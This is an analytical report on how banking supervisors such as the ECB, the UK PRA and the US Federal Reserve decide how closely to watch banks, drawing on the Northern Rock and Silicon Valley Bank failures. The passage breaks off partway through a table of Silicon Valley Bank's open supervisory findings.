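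In 2026 the ECB is reviewing how often and how deeply supervisors should assess less significant banks, particularly those that EU law classes as "small and non-complex". Its budget for overseeing less significant banks falls slightly that year, from €16.2 million to €15.4 million, while the budget for direct supervision rises to €351.6 million. At the same time, a new rule lets the ECB collect more data from banks with €3 billion or less in assets so that it can compare the results of supervisors' reviews, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Amending Regulation on the reporting of supervisory financial information under SSM* (2025).

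Replacing some examination with data makes sense for a savings bank that changes little from year to year. It would be riskier for a bank like Greensill, because the data are only as reliable as the bank's own records. To count as small and non-complex, a bank must generally have averaged no more than €5 billion in assets over the previous four years, so one that had recently grown very fast could still qualify if it met the other conditions. Supervisors could identify such a bank by checking its growth before they decide which banks get the lighter assessment.

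## Ranking firms by impact and closeness to failure: the UK Prudential Regulation Authority

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks and insurers, rates every bank on the harm it could do to the financial system and on how close it is to failing. The ECB's legal criteria, by contrast, almost entirely leave out the chance of failure. The PRA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), also scored firms by impact and probability, under a framework called ARROW. The FSA's mistakes in supervising one bank explain much of the PRA's present scheme.

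### Northern Rock under ARROW

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that had converted from a customer-owned building society into a bank. It grew quickly by borrowing from financial markets rather than from savers. When those markets seized up in August 2007, it ran short of cash and needed an emergency loan from the Bank of England. In mid-September its customers rushed to withdraw their money. According to the Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, this was the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The committee's MPs put most of the blame on the bank's directors.

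The FSA had rated Northern Rock as a high-impact firm. But the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, told MPs that it had thought the bank very unlikely to get into trouble (Professional Adviser, *FSA criticised over Northern Rock crisis*). That low probability rating decided how much attention the bank got. After the FSA's last full review, in February 2006, the supervisory team proposed another in two years, but managers chose three (Pollock, 2008, *FSA's many failings*, a BBC analysis of the FSA's internal audit).

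The auditors examined the FSA's supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007. They found that FSA rules hadn't required the team to give the review panel any serious financial analysis, so the team gave it none. Such analysis could have drawn attention to the bank's ambitious growth targets, thin margins and dependence on market funding, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The finance director's coming retirement was one of the few issues the panel picked out for close attention. The auditors couldn't check the reasoning behind the rating because nobody had kept formal records of the key meetings.

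Between full reviews, the FSA relied on what it called "close and continuous" supervision, which should have included regular reassessment of the bank's risks. According to Moore (2008), in *The blame game*, the FSA held eight meetings with Northern Rock in the audit period, none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in 2007. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings in the part of 2007 that the audit covered. Northern Rock was the only high-impact firm without a programme for reducing its risks. As the bank's business became riskier in 2006 and 2007, the supervisory team entered none of the new risks in the FSA's database, where they might have prompted senior staff to ask questions.

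Northern Rock's supervision was also poorly staffed. Until February 2007 its supervisors worked in departments or teams that mainly dealt with insurers. Three heads of department were responsible for the bank during the audit period, and none of them met its senior management. The department that supervised big banks had lost 20 staff in four years, while large takeovers at other banks had added to its workload.

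The FSA therefore had little evidence when it gave the bank a low probability of failure, and it then used that rating as a reason to collect little more. The auditors found no triggers that would have made staff reconsider how closely to watch the bank. Like the invented firm Crane, Northern Rock was ranked too low to get the supervision that might have corrected its ranking.

The FSA maintained that even acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome. Jayanth Varma, a finance professor, objected that it is always possible to criticise supervisors in hindsight (Varma, in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*). His objection is partly fair on the bank's funding, since the FSA had assumed that the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash in a crisis. It is weaker on the number of meetings, because the auditors compared Northern Rock with other banks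 that the FSA supervised at the same time. That comparison also suggests that Northern Rock's treatment was unusual, and a poor guide to how ARROW worked elsewhere.

The auditors recommended yearly reviews of high-impact firms and checks on supervisors every six months. The FSA planned to hire 100 more staff.

### Potential impact

The PRA began operating in April 2013. In January 2026 it regulated 1,254 firms, of which 568 were insurers and 686 were deposit-takers or large investment firms. Slightly more than half of those 686 were credit unions, which are small savings and loan cooperatives. The most recent full account of the PRA's approach to banking supervision is Prudential Regulation Authority (2023).

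Staff begin with potential impact, which for the PRA includes the harm a firm could do to the UK financial system by getting into difficulty or by the way it does business, as well as by failing. They put each bank in one of four categories:

- Category 1 firms could cause very significant disruption.
- Category 2 firms could cause some disruption.
- Category 3 firms could cause only minor disruption.
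- Category 4 firms have almost no capacity to cause disruption individually, although many of them failing together might.

The PRA calculates a score for each firm from the data it regularly reports, and uses the score to suggest a category. The score reflects the firm's size, links with other firms, complexity and type of business. Supervisors then check whether the suggested category overlooks anything, including whether other firms could take over the firm's services. They repeat this process every year and tell each firm its category.

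Calder, an invented bank, has £15 billion in assets and a score that suggests Category 3. Its supervisors put it in Category 2 because they know that it runs payroll payments for a fifth of the country's small employers and that no competitor could take these on in less than a few months. The ECB's size criterion would not capture this, though the ECB can reach a similar result by using its judgement about a bank's importance.

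The category determines how often and how deeply supervisors carry out their core checks, and it affects who makes the decisions. The Prudential Regulation Committee, which the Governor of the Bank of England chairs, takes key decisions about the largest firms. Most firms get an individual letter after each formal review, while those with the lowest impact usually get a standard letter for their group. The smallest credit unions have no named supervisor, and the PRA mostly monitors them together using automated checks of their data.

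Supervisors also consider how easily the Bank of England could manage a firm's failure without interrupting services that people depend on. In the simple model of supervisory hours, a firm whose failure is easier to manage would have a lower impact. The PRA does not try to prevent every failure, so a bank that can close over a weekend with its customers' money safe needs less attention than one of the same size that can't.

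The Bank of England's *The PRA's approach to banking supervision* (2012) set out the original scheme, which had five categories. The bottom two were for firms with "very little" and "almost no" capacity for disruption. The PRA reduced the number of categories to four in 2023.

### The Proactive Intervention Framework

The PRA records a bank's closeness to failure separately, as one of five stages in its Proactive Intervention Framework. Supervisors judge the stage from the bank's business, its management and controls, its capital and liquidity (the cash it can raise quickly), its ability to keep operating through disruption, and the wider economy. They deliberately ignore the bank's impact, so a small credit union and a large bank can be at the same stage.

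The authorities also use the stages to decide when to prepare for a failure. Every bank of any size has a recovery plan, which lists steps it could take to get out of trouble, such as selling a business. If those steps don't work, the Bank of England can put the bank into resolution, a process for winding it down or transferring it while its essential services continue. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme repays insured depositors.

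| Stage | The PRA's judgement | What the PRA and the firm do | Preparing for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk | Normal supervision | Routine planning |
| 2 | Moderate risk, because of weak finances, risk management or governance | The PRA supervises more intensively and may demand extra reports. The firm must correct the faults within a set period and update its recovery plan | The Bank of England may step up its planning, and the compensation scheme may check the firm's customer records |
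| 3 | The firm's survival is at risk unless it acts | The PRA may require new managers or directors, limit dividends and bonuses, restrict business, cap growth, or demand more capital or cash. The firm may have to use its recovery plan | The Bank of England may step up its planning if it hasn't already |
| 4 | Imminent risk, with some chance of correction | The PRA sets a timetable for recovery, usually with larger measures. The firm must act fast and show results | The authorities confirm that they are ready for the firm to fail |
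| 5 | The firm is in resolution or winding up | The firm's recovery has ended | The Bank of England oversees the failure, and the compensation scheme may repay savers or fund a transfer of their accounts |

This partly addresses the auditors' complaint about missing triggers, because every firm is always at some stage and a move up should bring a response. But the move still depends on judgement, as no particular capital ratio or rate of deposit loss automatically puts a bank in Stage 3.

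The 2023 version is also looser than the original. In 2012 the Bank of England promised to review each firm's stage at least once a year and whenever something important changed, whereas the PRA now promises regular updates. Under the original design, when a firm reached Stage 2, the authorities would review its resolution plan together and the compensation scheme would check its customer records. The authorities now "may" do such things, where relevant. This lets staff skip unnecessary work, but it also makes it easier for them to put off work that a firm needs.

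### Why the stage is secret

The PRA tells firms their impact category but not their stage. It wants investors and trading partners to judge a bank's health for themselves, and it worries that publishing its own view could make a crisis worse. That worry is reasonable, because news that a bank had moved to Stage 4 could start the run supervisors were trying to prevent.

Keeping the stage from the bank itself is harder to justify. In 2012 the Bank of England wanted to tell firms their stages as a simple summary of its view of them, but decided against it because European law might have required some firms to publish them. It planned to talk to the Treasury about changing the law. Britain has since left the EU, but the PRA still doesn't routinely tell firms their stages, and the only reasons it gave in 2023 concerned markets. Similar disclosure rules survive in British law, so the same difficulty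 may well remain.

A bank can often guess its stage anyway from the PRA's actions. For example, a bank is unlikely to be at Stage 1 if the PRA has just stopped its dividend and capped its growth.

### Calder Bank gets into trouble

Calder's supervision depends on both ratings. In January 2027 it is a Category 2 bank at Stage 1 and has just had its formal review. It gets the normal checks and meetings for that category, plus a letter to its board about its main risks.

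In June, Calder's data show that a few brokers now supply a third of its deposits. Supervisors visit and find that its managers can't estimate how much cash it would lose in a bad week. They move it to Stage 2, ask for weekly liquidity figures and appoint an outside firm to check them. Calder has six months to fix its controls.

By December Calder has missed the deadline and lost money on property loans. Supervisors move it to Stage 3, stop its dividend, cap its lending and require it to replace its chief risk officer. Calder offers a portfolio of car loans for sale, an option in its recovery plan. The Bank of England starts detailed work on how to keep the payroll payments going if the bank fails.

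In March 2028 large depositors begin to leave, and the bank may soon fall below the minimum conditions for its licence. At Stage 4 it has three weeks to complete the sale or find a buyer for the whole bank. It can return to a lower stage if it succeeds, and the authorities have already had several months to prepare in case it fails.

Calder was in Category 2 throughout, because its failure would have done the same damage in January 2027 as in March 2028. The model of supervisory hours gives a rough idea of how much its supervision should have grown. Suppose its failure would cost £1 billion and, without supervision, its chance of failing in a year is 0.5 percent at Stage 1, 2.5 percent at Stage 2 and 12.5 percent at Stage 3. As before, each weekly hour removes about 9.5 percent of the remaining expected loss. If the last weekly hour at other firms prevents £100,000 of expected loss a year,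 Calder should get about 16 hours a week at Stage 1, 32 at Stage 2 and 48 at Stage 3.

The danger rises 25-fold but the hours only triple, because the model assumes diminishing returns. The extra 32 hours a week are still most of a full-time job. A supervisor with no spare staff would have to take them from other work, which gives it a reason to hope that Calder is still at Stage 1.

### From yearly to two-yearly reviews

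The PRA's main scheduled check on these judgements is the Periodic Summary Meeting, an internal review of a firm's risks that also sets the plan for supervising it. The firm's supervisors take part, along with senior staff, risk specialists and others who don't supervise the firm day to day. In the 2012 design, every firm had one each year.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) announced in January 2026 that it would move to a two-year review cycle. Some firms had already moved, and larger firms were to start from 1 March. Its business plan (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2026) confirms that the change applies to all firms. The PRA argues that supervisors' plans already run for longer than a year, and that fewer formal reviews will give them more time to find and fix the main risks. It also wants to reduce the burden on firms.

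The PRA is also cutting about 140 full-time posts, or just under 10 percent of its staff, according to a June 2026 letter to a House of Lords committee from Woods (2026), then its chief executive. Some of the savings will pay for better data systems. Katharine Braddick was due to succeed Woods in July and may change the plan.

The effect of the longer cycle depends on how quickly a bank can go wrong. If a bank goes from healthy to failing in six months, starting on a random date, a yearly review has a 50 percent chance of falling within those months, and a review every two years has a 25 percent chance. If the decline takes 18 months, a yearly review is certain to fall within it, and a review every two years has a 75 percent chance.

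Supervisors can also notice trouble between reviews, through the data banks send in and the meetings they hold with them. They can change a bank's stage at any time. If this routine work catches 90 percent of six-month declines, and a review held in time catches the rest, the PRA would miss 5 percent of them with yearly reviews and 7.5 percent with two-yearly ones. If routine work catches only 20 percent, the PRA would miss 40 percent with yearly reviews and 60 percent with two-yearly ones. The longer cycle therefore adds little risk unless routine supervision is poor.

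Northern Rock had poor routine supervision, and its last full review was 19 months before the run. Yearly reviews would have put the next one in February 2007, about seven months before the run. The two-year interval that the FSA team had wanted would have put it in February 2008, five months after the run. The PRA has now chosen a two-year interval for all firms, although the auditors had recommended yearly reviews for high-impact firms. The comparison isn't exact, since the PRA collects more data than the FSA did and assigns each firm a stage, based on its closeness to failure, that staff can update between reviews.

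Neither timetable would help with the fastest failures. Large depositors can now empty a bank in a couple of days, so supervisors have to find the weakness well before the run begins. The PRA is changing its liquidity rules in response to the mainly American bank runs of 2023. It has also set up a joint unit with the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, to give fast-growing firms a single point of contact. The unit could help supervisors notice risky growth, but firms join voluntarily and its purpose is to help them expand.

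### Slow or lenient judgement

A supervisor who knows a bank's managers well may be slow to conclude that they are failing. Moving a bank up a stage also makes work for the supervisor and starts an argument with the bank. It implies, too, that the earlier rating was wrong. A fixed trigger would avoid some of these problems, but it would produce false alarms, and banks would manage their figures to stay just short of it.

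The PRA accepts that events will sometimes prove its supervisors wrong. Its main safeguards are that senior staff take the major decisions and that people who don't supervise the firm regularly review the judgements. It also tells firms not to treat its decisions as a negotiation. These are sensible answers to what happened at Northern Rock, where the regulator's senior managers were barely involved. But the PRA has just halved the frequency of the Periodic Summary Meeting, one of the main occasions for people outside the supervision team to challenge its judgements.

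The Lords committee had a different concern about the PRA's judgement, that its supervisors were too cautious and lacked practical experience of the firms. It recommended a formal staff exchange with industry, a review of pay and less frequent rotation. Woods replied that the PRA already arranges some exchanges, but that a large scheme could create conflicts of interest. The PRA doesn't try to match private-sector pay, and it moves managers on after at most five years.

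Woods also cited a survey in which 95 percent of firms agreed that they had an effective relationship with the PRA, though he admitted that some people would be sceptical of the result. The result suggests that supervisors communicate well, but scepticism is warranted because firms might be just as happy with a supervisor who was too lenient.

### Secret mistakes

Because the stages are secret, nobody outside the PRA can check how good they are. They can't tell, for example, whether banks that failed had been at Stage 3 for two years or at Stage 1 a month earlier. The public learned how the FSA had rated Northern Rock only because the bank failed and the FSA published a summary of its audit, which Varma suspected was somewhat sanitised.

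The law requires the PRA to investigate events that suggest a regulatory failure and report on them to the Treasury. The PRA adds that a firm's failure doesn't automatically count as a regulatory failure. But an investigation after a disaster covers only the mistakes that led to it. The public would not learn that a risky bank had spent years at Stage 1 and survived by luck, or that a sound bank had spent years under restrictions it didn't need.

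The PRA could publish more without naming any bank. In 2012 the Bank of England planned for the PRA's annual report to give the number of firms at each stage, but the 2023 account of the framework does not include this commitment. These counts, along with the number of firms that moved between stages each year, would at least show whether supervisors tend to move firms up gradually or only at the last moment. The PRA could also publish the past stages of banks that have already failed, since doing so could no longer cause a run on them.

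## Matching teams to size bands: the US Federal Reserve

Like the ECB, the Federal Reserve sorts banks mainly by size, but it divides them into more groups, each with a different kind of team. It calls each group a portfolio and runs a separate supervisory programme for it. Small banks get only visiting examiners, while the very largest have national specialists and a committee as well as their own teams.

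The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, updated in June 2026, gives the size of each portfolio at the end of 2025.

| Programme | Which firms | Number | Assets ($ trillion) | Who does the work | Main ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | US firms under $10 billion | 3,316 | 3.1 | Visiting examination teams | RFI, CAMELS |
| Regional and foreign | US firms from $10 to $100 billion; foreign banks with under $100 billion in the US | 238 | 4.4 | Mostly visiting teams | RFI, CAMELS, ROCA |
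| Large and foreign | Other US firms over $100 billion; foreign banks with over $100 billion in the US | 33 | 9.7 | Dedicated teams, overseen from Washington | LFI |
| G-SIB | The eight biggest and most complex US firms | 8 | 16.7 | Dedicated teams, national specialists and a central committee | LFI |

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is one whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The eight G-SIBs hold almost half of the assets that the Federal Reserve supervises, while community firms make up 92 percent of the firms it supervises and hold 9 percent of the assets.

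The Federal Reserve sometimes moves the boundaries between programmes. In mid-2025 the large and foreign programme covered 173 firms because it included every foreign bank with an American office, however small. By the end of the year the Federal Reserve had transferred 140 small foreign banks to the regional programme, which removed four fifths of the firms from the large and foreign programme but only about an eighth of the assets.

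### Below $100 billion

A sound bank's rating generally follows the same 12-to-18-month cycle as its full examinations. Other agencies also do much of the work at community firms. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies but directly supervises only 647 of their banks, the ones with a state charter that have chosen to join the Federal Reserve System. The FDIC or another federal agency examines the rest, often along with the state.

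The parent company gets an RFI rating, which covers its risk management, its financial condition and the possible impact of its other businesses on the bank. The bank gets a CAMELS rating, for capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. ROCA is a similar scheme for the American branches of foreign banks.

In the time logs that Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend analysed, companies above the $10 billion line received on average about 22 times as many supervisory hours as those below it. But that average covers both a $12 billion regional bank and JPMorgan Chase.

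### Why the biggest banks have a national committee

In 2010 the Federal Reserve set up the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC) to oversee the firms that could do most harm to the financial system. Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors had judged large banks mostly one at a time. Yellen (2015), then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in her speech *Improving the Oversight of Large Financial Institutions* that "we looked closely at the trees" and not enough at the forest. She added that the Federal Reserve had made poor use of the expertise spread across its regional Reserve Banks. In 2025 the Federal Reserve renamed the LISCC programme after the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs).

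The supervisory team assigned to a bank can find out that the bank relies on overnight loans from a few lenders, but it can't easily tell that five other banks rely on the same ones. This shared reliance turns one bank's trouble into a crisis. The simple model of supervisory hours also leaves out such links between banks.

Yellen also hoped that a wider group of decision-makers would be a check on supervisors who had grown too close to one bank.

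The programme covered 16 firms when she spoke and now covers eight. Three of the firms that left were the American operations of Barclays, Credit Suisse and Deutsche Bank, which moved to the large and foreign programme in 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022) records an agreement that LISCC specialists in capital, cyber security and money laundering would keep working on all three. This is a sensible way to move a firm down a tier, because changing portfolio doesn't immediately reduce the firm's risks.

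### A year in the G-SIB programme

The Federal Reserve began publishing its internal manuals for the programme in December 2025, with the confidential parts removed. It is still rewriting them to match the new name and policies. Under the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), each of the eight firms has a dedicated team at one of four Reserve Banks: Boston, New York, Richmond or San Francisco. Five specialist programmes work across all eight firms, covering capital, liquidity, governance and controls, planning for failure, and the monitoring of new risks. An operating committee of senior officers from Washington and several Reserve Banks oversees the teams and programmes, and its chair approves the yearly plan and every firm's ratings.

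The committee plans the year for all eight firms together. Much of the plan consists of horizontal examinations, which cover the same subject at two or more firms. Sometimes one team goes to every firm, which suits a new activity that supervisors don't yet understand. Otherwise a different team examines each firm, and all the teams work from the same list of objectives.

Comparing banks helps an examiner judge each one's assumptions. Suppose a bank assumes that 10 percent of its business deposits would leave in a crisis. An examiner who knows only that bank would find it hard to say whether this is optimistic. If the other seven banks assume between 20 and 30 percent, the examiner has a good reason to press the first bank for its evidence.

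A full examination can take four or five months on top of the time spent examining the bank. Preparation starts eight to twelve weeks beforehand, and senior staff must review the scope at least 50 days ahead. Afterwards the team has up to 60 days to send the bank its letter. For urgent matters, programme leaders can approve a faster version with three to five examiners, a shorter scope and an email instead of the formal letter.

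The programme adds to the delay by generally basing its findings and ratings on examinations alone, although dedicated teams spend much of their time on routine monitoring. A team that spots a problem in a bank's daily reports normally has to get an examination onto the plan before it can order the bank to fix it. This protects banks from half-formed judgements, but it delays the fix when the team's first impression was right.

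### The large banks below the top eight

Firms in the large and foreign programme also have dedicated teams, but their Reserve Banks run the supervision, and a section in Washington oversees it. The two large-bank programmes sometimes examine firms together. For these joint examinations, a steering group of five to ten people, with a co-chair from each programme, approves the scope and reviews the findings.

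Horizontal examinations used to include all or nearly all of the large and foreign firms, with the same scope for each. Since the start of 2026 the Federal Reserve has run smaller ones, grouping firms by size, complexity, business and risk, and it may leave some firms out. It also decides each year whether the benefit of these reviews justifies their cost. Examiners may still point out the best practice they have seen, but they no longer criticise a firm for not adopting it.

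This moves hours towards the riskier firms, in line with the simple model. But supervisors learn less about the firms they leave out, and comparing four similar banks is a weaker check than comparing thirty.

### What now counts as a finding

Michelle Bowman became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025. In October that year, the Fed issued a Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles, which told examiners to concentrate on faults that significantly threaten a firm's safety and to give less priority to faults in procedure or paperwork. An update, dated April 2026 and published in May, clarified that examiners may issue a matter requiring attention only if the fault threatens the firm's safety or the financial system, or involves a past, present or imminent breach of the law. Examiners can record anything less as a "supervisory observation", which doesn't oblige the bank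 to act.

The principles also reduce checking. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, the programme's examiners used to run a separate examination to confirm that a bank had corrected a fault, even after the bank's internal auditors had approved the correction. Supervisors now avoid repeating the auditors' work if they consider the auditors effective. They also rely as far as possible on examinations by the other federal agencies.

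The number of open findings fell quickly in the second half of 2025. The mid-year figures below come from the December 2025 edition of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*.

| Firms | Open findings, mid-2025 | Open findings, end of 2025 | Change | Findings per firm, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 1,359 | 1,007 | −26% | 0.3 |
| US regional | 274 | 154 | −44% | 1.6 |
| Large US, outside the top eight | 297 | 162 | −45% | 10 |
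| Large foreign | 302 | 174 | −42% | 10 |
| G-SIB | 230 | 121 | −47% | 15 |

The total across all five groups fell by about a third in six months, from 2,462 to 1,618. Banks may have corrected many of these faults, and new findings at community and regional banks were already falling in the first half of the year, before the principles existed. But the principles applied for the last two months of the period, and the totals don't separate faults that banks corrected from faults that examiners dropped as no longer serious enough.

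Later counts will be even harder to interpret because in February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing every open safety finding against the new standard, closing those that didn't meet it or downgrading them to observations. It planned to finish by the middle of the year. A series that uses the number of findings to measure how safe American banks are should probably stop in 2025.

### The new rating rule

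Firms with $100 billion or more in assets get a Large Financial Institution (LFI) rating, which has separate grades for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The two lowest grades are Deficient-1 and Deficient-2, with Deficient-2 the worse. Under the old rule, either grade in any one of the three parts meant the firm was not "well managed". The firm could then make few acquisitions, and the Federal Reserve presumed that it would take enforcement action against the firm. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Revisions to Large Financial Institution Rating System* (2025), about two thirds of large American firms had at least one such grade in late 2024.

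Since 16 January 2026, a firm with one Deficient-1 grade can count as well managed. A firm still loses that status if it has two Deficient-1 grades or one Deficient-2. The share of well-managed firms rose as soon as the rule took effect, although the firms had not changed. The share had already been rising under the old rule. About half of large firms had satisfactory grades in all three parts in mid-2025, and most did by the end of the year.

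The change mainly helps firms with poor governance and controls, because the vast majority of low grades in mid-2025 were for that component. In May 2026, the three bank supervisors and their state counterparts proposed revising CAMELS too, to better reflect a bank's overall condition.

### Material financial risk

Bowman's case starts from the shortage of examiners. Examiners who spend time on missing documents have less time for a bank's loans and funding, and managers who receive thirty findings may fix the easy ones first. The old ratings also sorted firms poorly. If two thirds of firms fail, the grade does little to show which of them need more attention. The Federal Reserve considers the governance grade more subjective than the other two, so firms had reason to complain that the consequences were disproportionate.

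Bowman adds that examiners tend to hold community banks to standards written for large firms. American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks* reports that she suggested separating the community programme from the others to remove this temptation.

The main objection to making examiners first show that a fault threatens the bank is about timing. Poor controls often come before losses, and a bank can report good figures until shortly before it fails. Examiners would then have to estimate the chance of failure, which is the number supervisors know least about.

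FindKnowDo's *Fed Vice Chair Details Plan to Tailor Bank Regulation and Supervision* quotes Bowman as saying that strong risk management "remains essential" and that examiners will still issue findings about it where appropriate. The disagreement is over how sure an examiner must be before forcing a bank to act.

Her argument is strongest for paperwork faults at small banks, where the harm from a mistake is limited. It is much weaker for the G-SIBs, which average about $2 trillion in assets each. At that size, it can be worth making a bank correct a fault even if it is unlikely to matter. The Federal Reserve could test the new standard by tracking how many observations later become formal findings and how large the problems have grown by then.

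### Fewer staff and five regions

The Federal Reserve plans to cut about 150 people, or 30 percent, from its supervision division in Washington. The cut is measured against authorised posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025), so fewer than 150 people will leave if some of those posts were already vacant. The planned cut for the Federal Reserve as a whole is 10 percent.

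Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, argued that the cut would make supervisors slower and less forceful when they find a risk. In Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025), he says the Federal Reserve took nearly a decade to build its capacity. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Reserve to explain the plan, which she saw as part of a wider loosening that would make big bank failures more likely.

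Most examiners work for the Reserve Banks, while the Washington division includes the chair of the G-SIB operating committee and the section that oversees large and foreign firms. The cut therefore falls largely on the central coordination that the Federal Reserve built after 2008. Bowman wanted to make the cut through retirements and voluntary departures as far as possible, which is kinder than layoffs but gives managers less control over which skills they lose.

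In October 2026, Bowman gave her reasons for the move to five regions in a speech reported by 杨 in *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman：重组区域架构并调整资产门槛*. She said that committees delayed decisions and let people avoid responsibility for them, which weakened examiners' incentive to act. Reserve Bank staff will still do the work under the regional leaders, and the Federal Reserve will use fewer committees.

The G-SIB programme already makes one named official formally accountable for each decision. But several groups review an examination before the bank hears the result, and Bowman is probably right that this slows the process. The risk is that a regional leader will see only that region's banks, which is close to the problem LISCC was meant to solve. The size of that risk depends largely on whether the horizontal examinations survive.

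Bowman also announced that the Federal Reserve would consider raising the asset thresholds that trigger stricter rules on capital, liquidity and stress tests, and then updating them every five years. Fixed thresholds eventually pull in banks that grow no faster than the economy. A bank with $70 billion in assets that grows by 5 percent a year, roughly in line with the economy in cash terms, passes $100 billion in a little over seven years. Higher thresholds would spare that bank, but they would also let a bank that doubles in size in a year or two, as Silicon Valley Bank did before it moved to a different supervisory portfolio in 2021, grow larger under lighter rules.

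## When a firm outgrows its supervisors: Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Its assets almost quadrupled in the three years to the end of 2021, which moved it from the Federal Reserve's regional portfolio into the one for large banks. It failed on 10 March 2023, while its new supervisors were still drafting their first enforcement action against it. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $16 billion.

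Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered an internal review three days after the bank closed. Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote it in under seven weeks, and they concede in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that they had the benefit of hindsight. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG) then investigated separately and published its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The Federal Reserve also released letters and ratings that it normally keeps secret, so outsiders can follow the supervisors' decisions almost month by month.

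### How the bank failed

Start-ups raise money in large sums and deposit it until they need to spend it. When venture capital boomed in 2020 and 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's deposits swelled. About 94 percent of them were above the insured limit, compared with 41 percent at other large banks outside the top eight, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Uninsured depositors have the most reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

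The bank put much of this money into long-dated, government-backed bonds. These hardly ever default, but their price falls when interest rates rise. Accounting rules let a bank keep such bonds on its books at cost if it intends to hold them until they mature, so the fall in price didn't reduce Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital. At the end of 2021 the unrealized loss on these bonds was $1.3 billion. A year later it was $15.2 billion, nearly equal to the bank's equity of $15.5 billion.

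Meanwhile, its customers were raising less money and spending the cash they had. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and the following morning they asked to withdraw another $100 billion. California's bank regulator closed the bank that day.

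The table shows the bank's growth alongside its supervisors' actions. The asset figures for 2018 to 2020 come from PortfolioSavvy's *Shareable Research Card*, a compilation of company filings.

| Year | Assets at year end ($ billion) | Overall rating issued that year (1 is best) | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57 | 2 | The Federal Reserve raised the line for its large-bank portfolio from $50 billion to $100 billion |
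| 2019 | 71 | 2 | Examiners warned that the bank's funding was concentrated and could leave quickly, but rated its liquidity 1 |
| 2020 | 116 | 2 | The Federal Reserve paused on-site work in the pandemic and cancelled five examinations of the bank |
| 2021 | 211 | 2 | The bank changed portfolio, and its new supervisors issued six findings on liquidity |
| 2022 | 212 | 3 | The new supervisors issued their first ratings, and later a finding on interest-rate risk |

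### Twenty-seven months

The bank's assets first passed $100 billion in December 2020, and it failed 27 months later. The time went roughly as follows.

| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for average assets to pass $100 billion | December 2020 to June 2021 | 6 |
| Starting the first large-bank examination | June to mid-August 2021 | 2 |
| Carrying out that examination and reporting on it | Mid-August to early November 2021 | 2.5 |
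| Gathering evidence for a lower rating | November 2021 to August 2022 | 9.5 |
| Drafting an enforcement agreement | August 2022 to March 2023 | 7, unfinished |

The first step comes from the rule, which counts a bank as large only when its assets average more than $100 billion over four quarters. This stops a brief spike from moving a bank between tiers. Based on quarter-end figures, Silicon Valley Bank's average exceeded $100 billion by the end of March 2021, but the Federal Reserve dates the crossing to June, when the bank had about $161 billion in assets.

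Supervisors mostly didn't use those six months to prepare. Staff told Barr's reviewers that senior officials worried about seeming to "pull forward" large-bank standards to a bank that was still legally a regional one, according to the Federal Reserve's chapter on supervision. The San Francisco Reserve Bank asked Washington for 12 more people in March 2021, and Washington approved half in May and half in June. The Reserve Bank chose a team leader in June and two senior managers in August. The team wasn't complete until August 2022, when the bank had grown by another $50 billion.

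The first examination found basic faults in the bank's liquidity management. In autumn 2021 the new team proposed lowering the bank's liquidity rating and discussed lowering its management rating. But the regional team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they needed more evidence to contradict that judgment. They deferred the ratings by six months so the new team could examine the bank's governance. That examination ended in May 2022, and the bank received its new ratings on 17 August.

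A poor governance rating normally leads to an informal enforcement agreement. Supervisors began writing one, but it was still a draft when the bank failed. It had to pass through the San Francisco Reserve Bank, two divisions in Washington and the California regulator, and supervisors also considered waiting for the results of further examinations.

Some of this time was unavoidable, since even an urgent examination takes weeks. But more than 16 of the 27 months came after the new team had found serious faults. Moving the bank into the upper tier sooner would have shortened the early steps, but not those 16 months.

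The stricter rules also took effect gradually. The bank had to meet the large-bank liquidity standards from July 2022, and its first Federal Reserve stress test would have been in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's chapter on regulation. So in the bank's first year as a large bank, supervisors could cite weak practices but few rule violations.

The earlier decision to raise the threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion had a bigger effect. The Federal Reserve estimates that it delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. Examiners and managers had begun to discuss the move to the large-bank portfolio in 2017, but after the threshold rose, the bank made no plan to prepare for the move.

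### Thirty-one open findings

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open safety findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. The subjects of those findings reflect less well on the supervision than their number does.

| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside suppliers | 15 |
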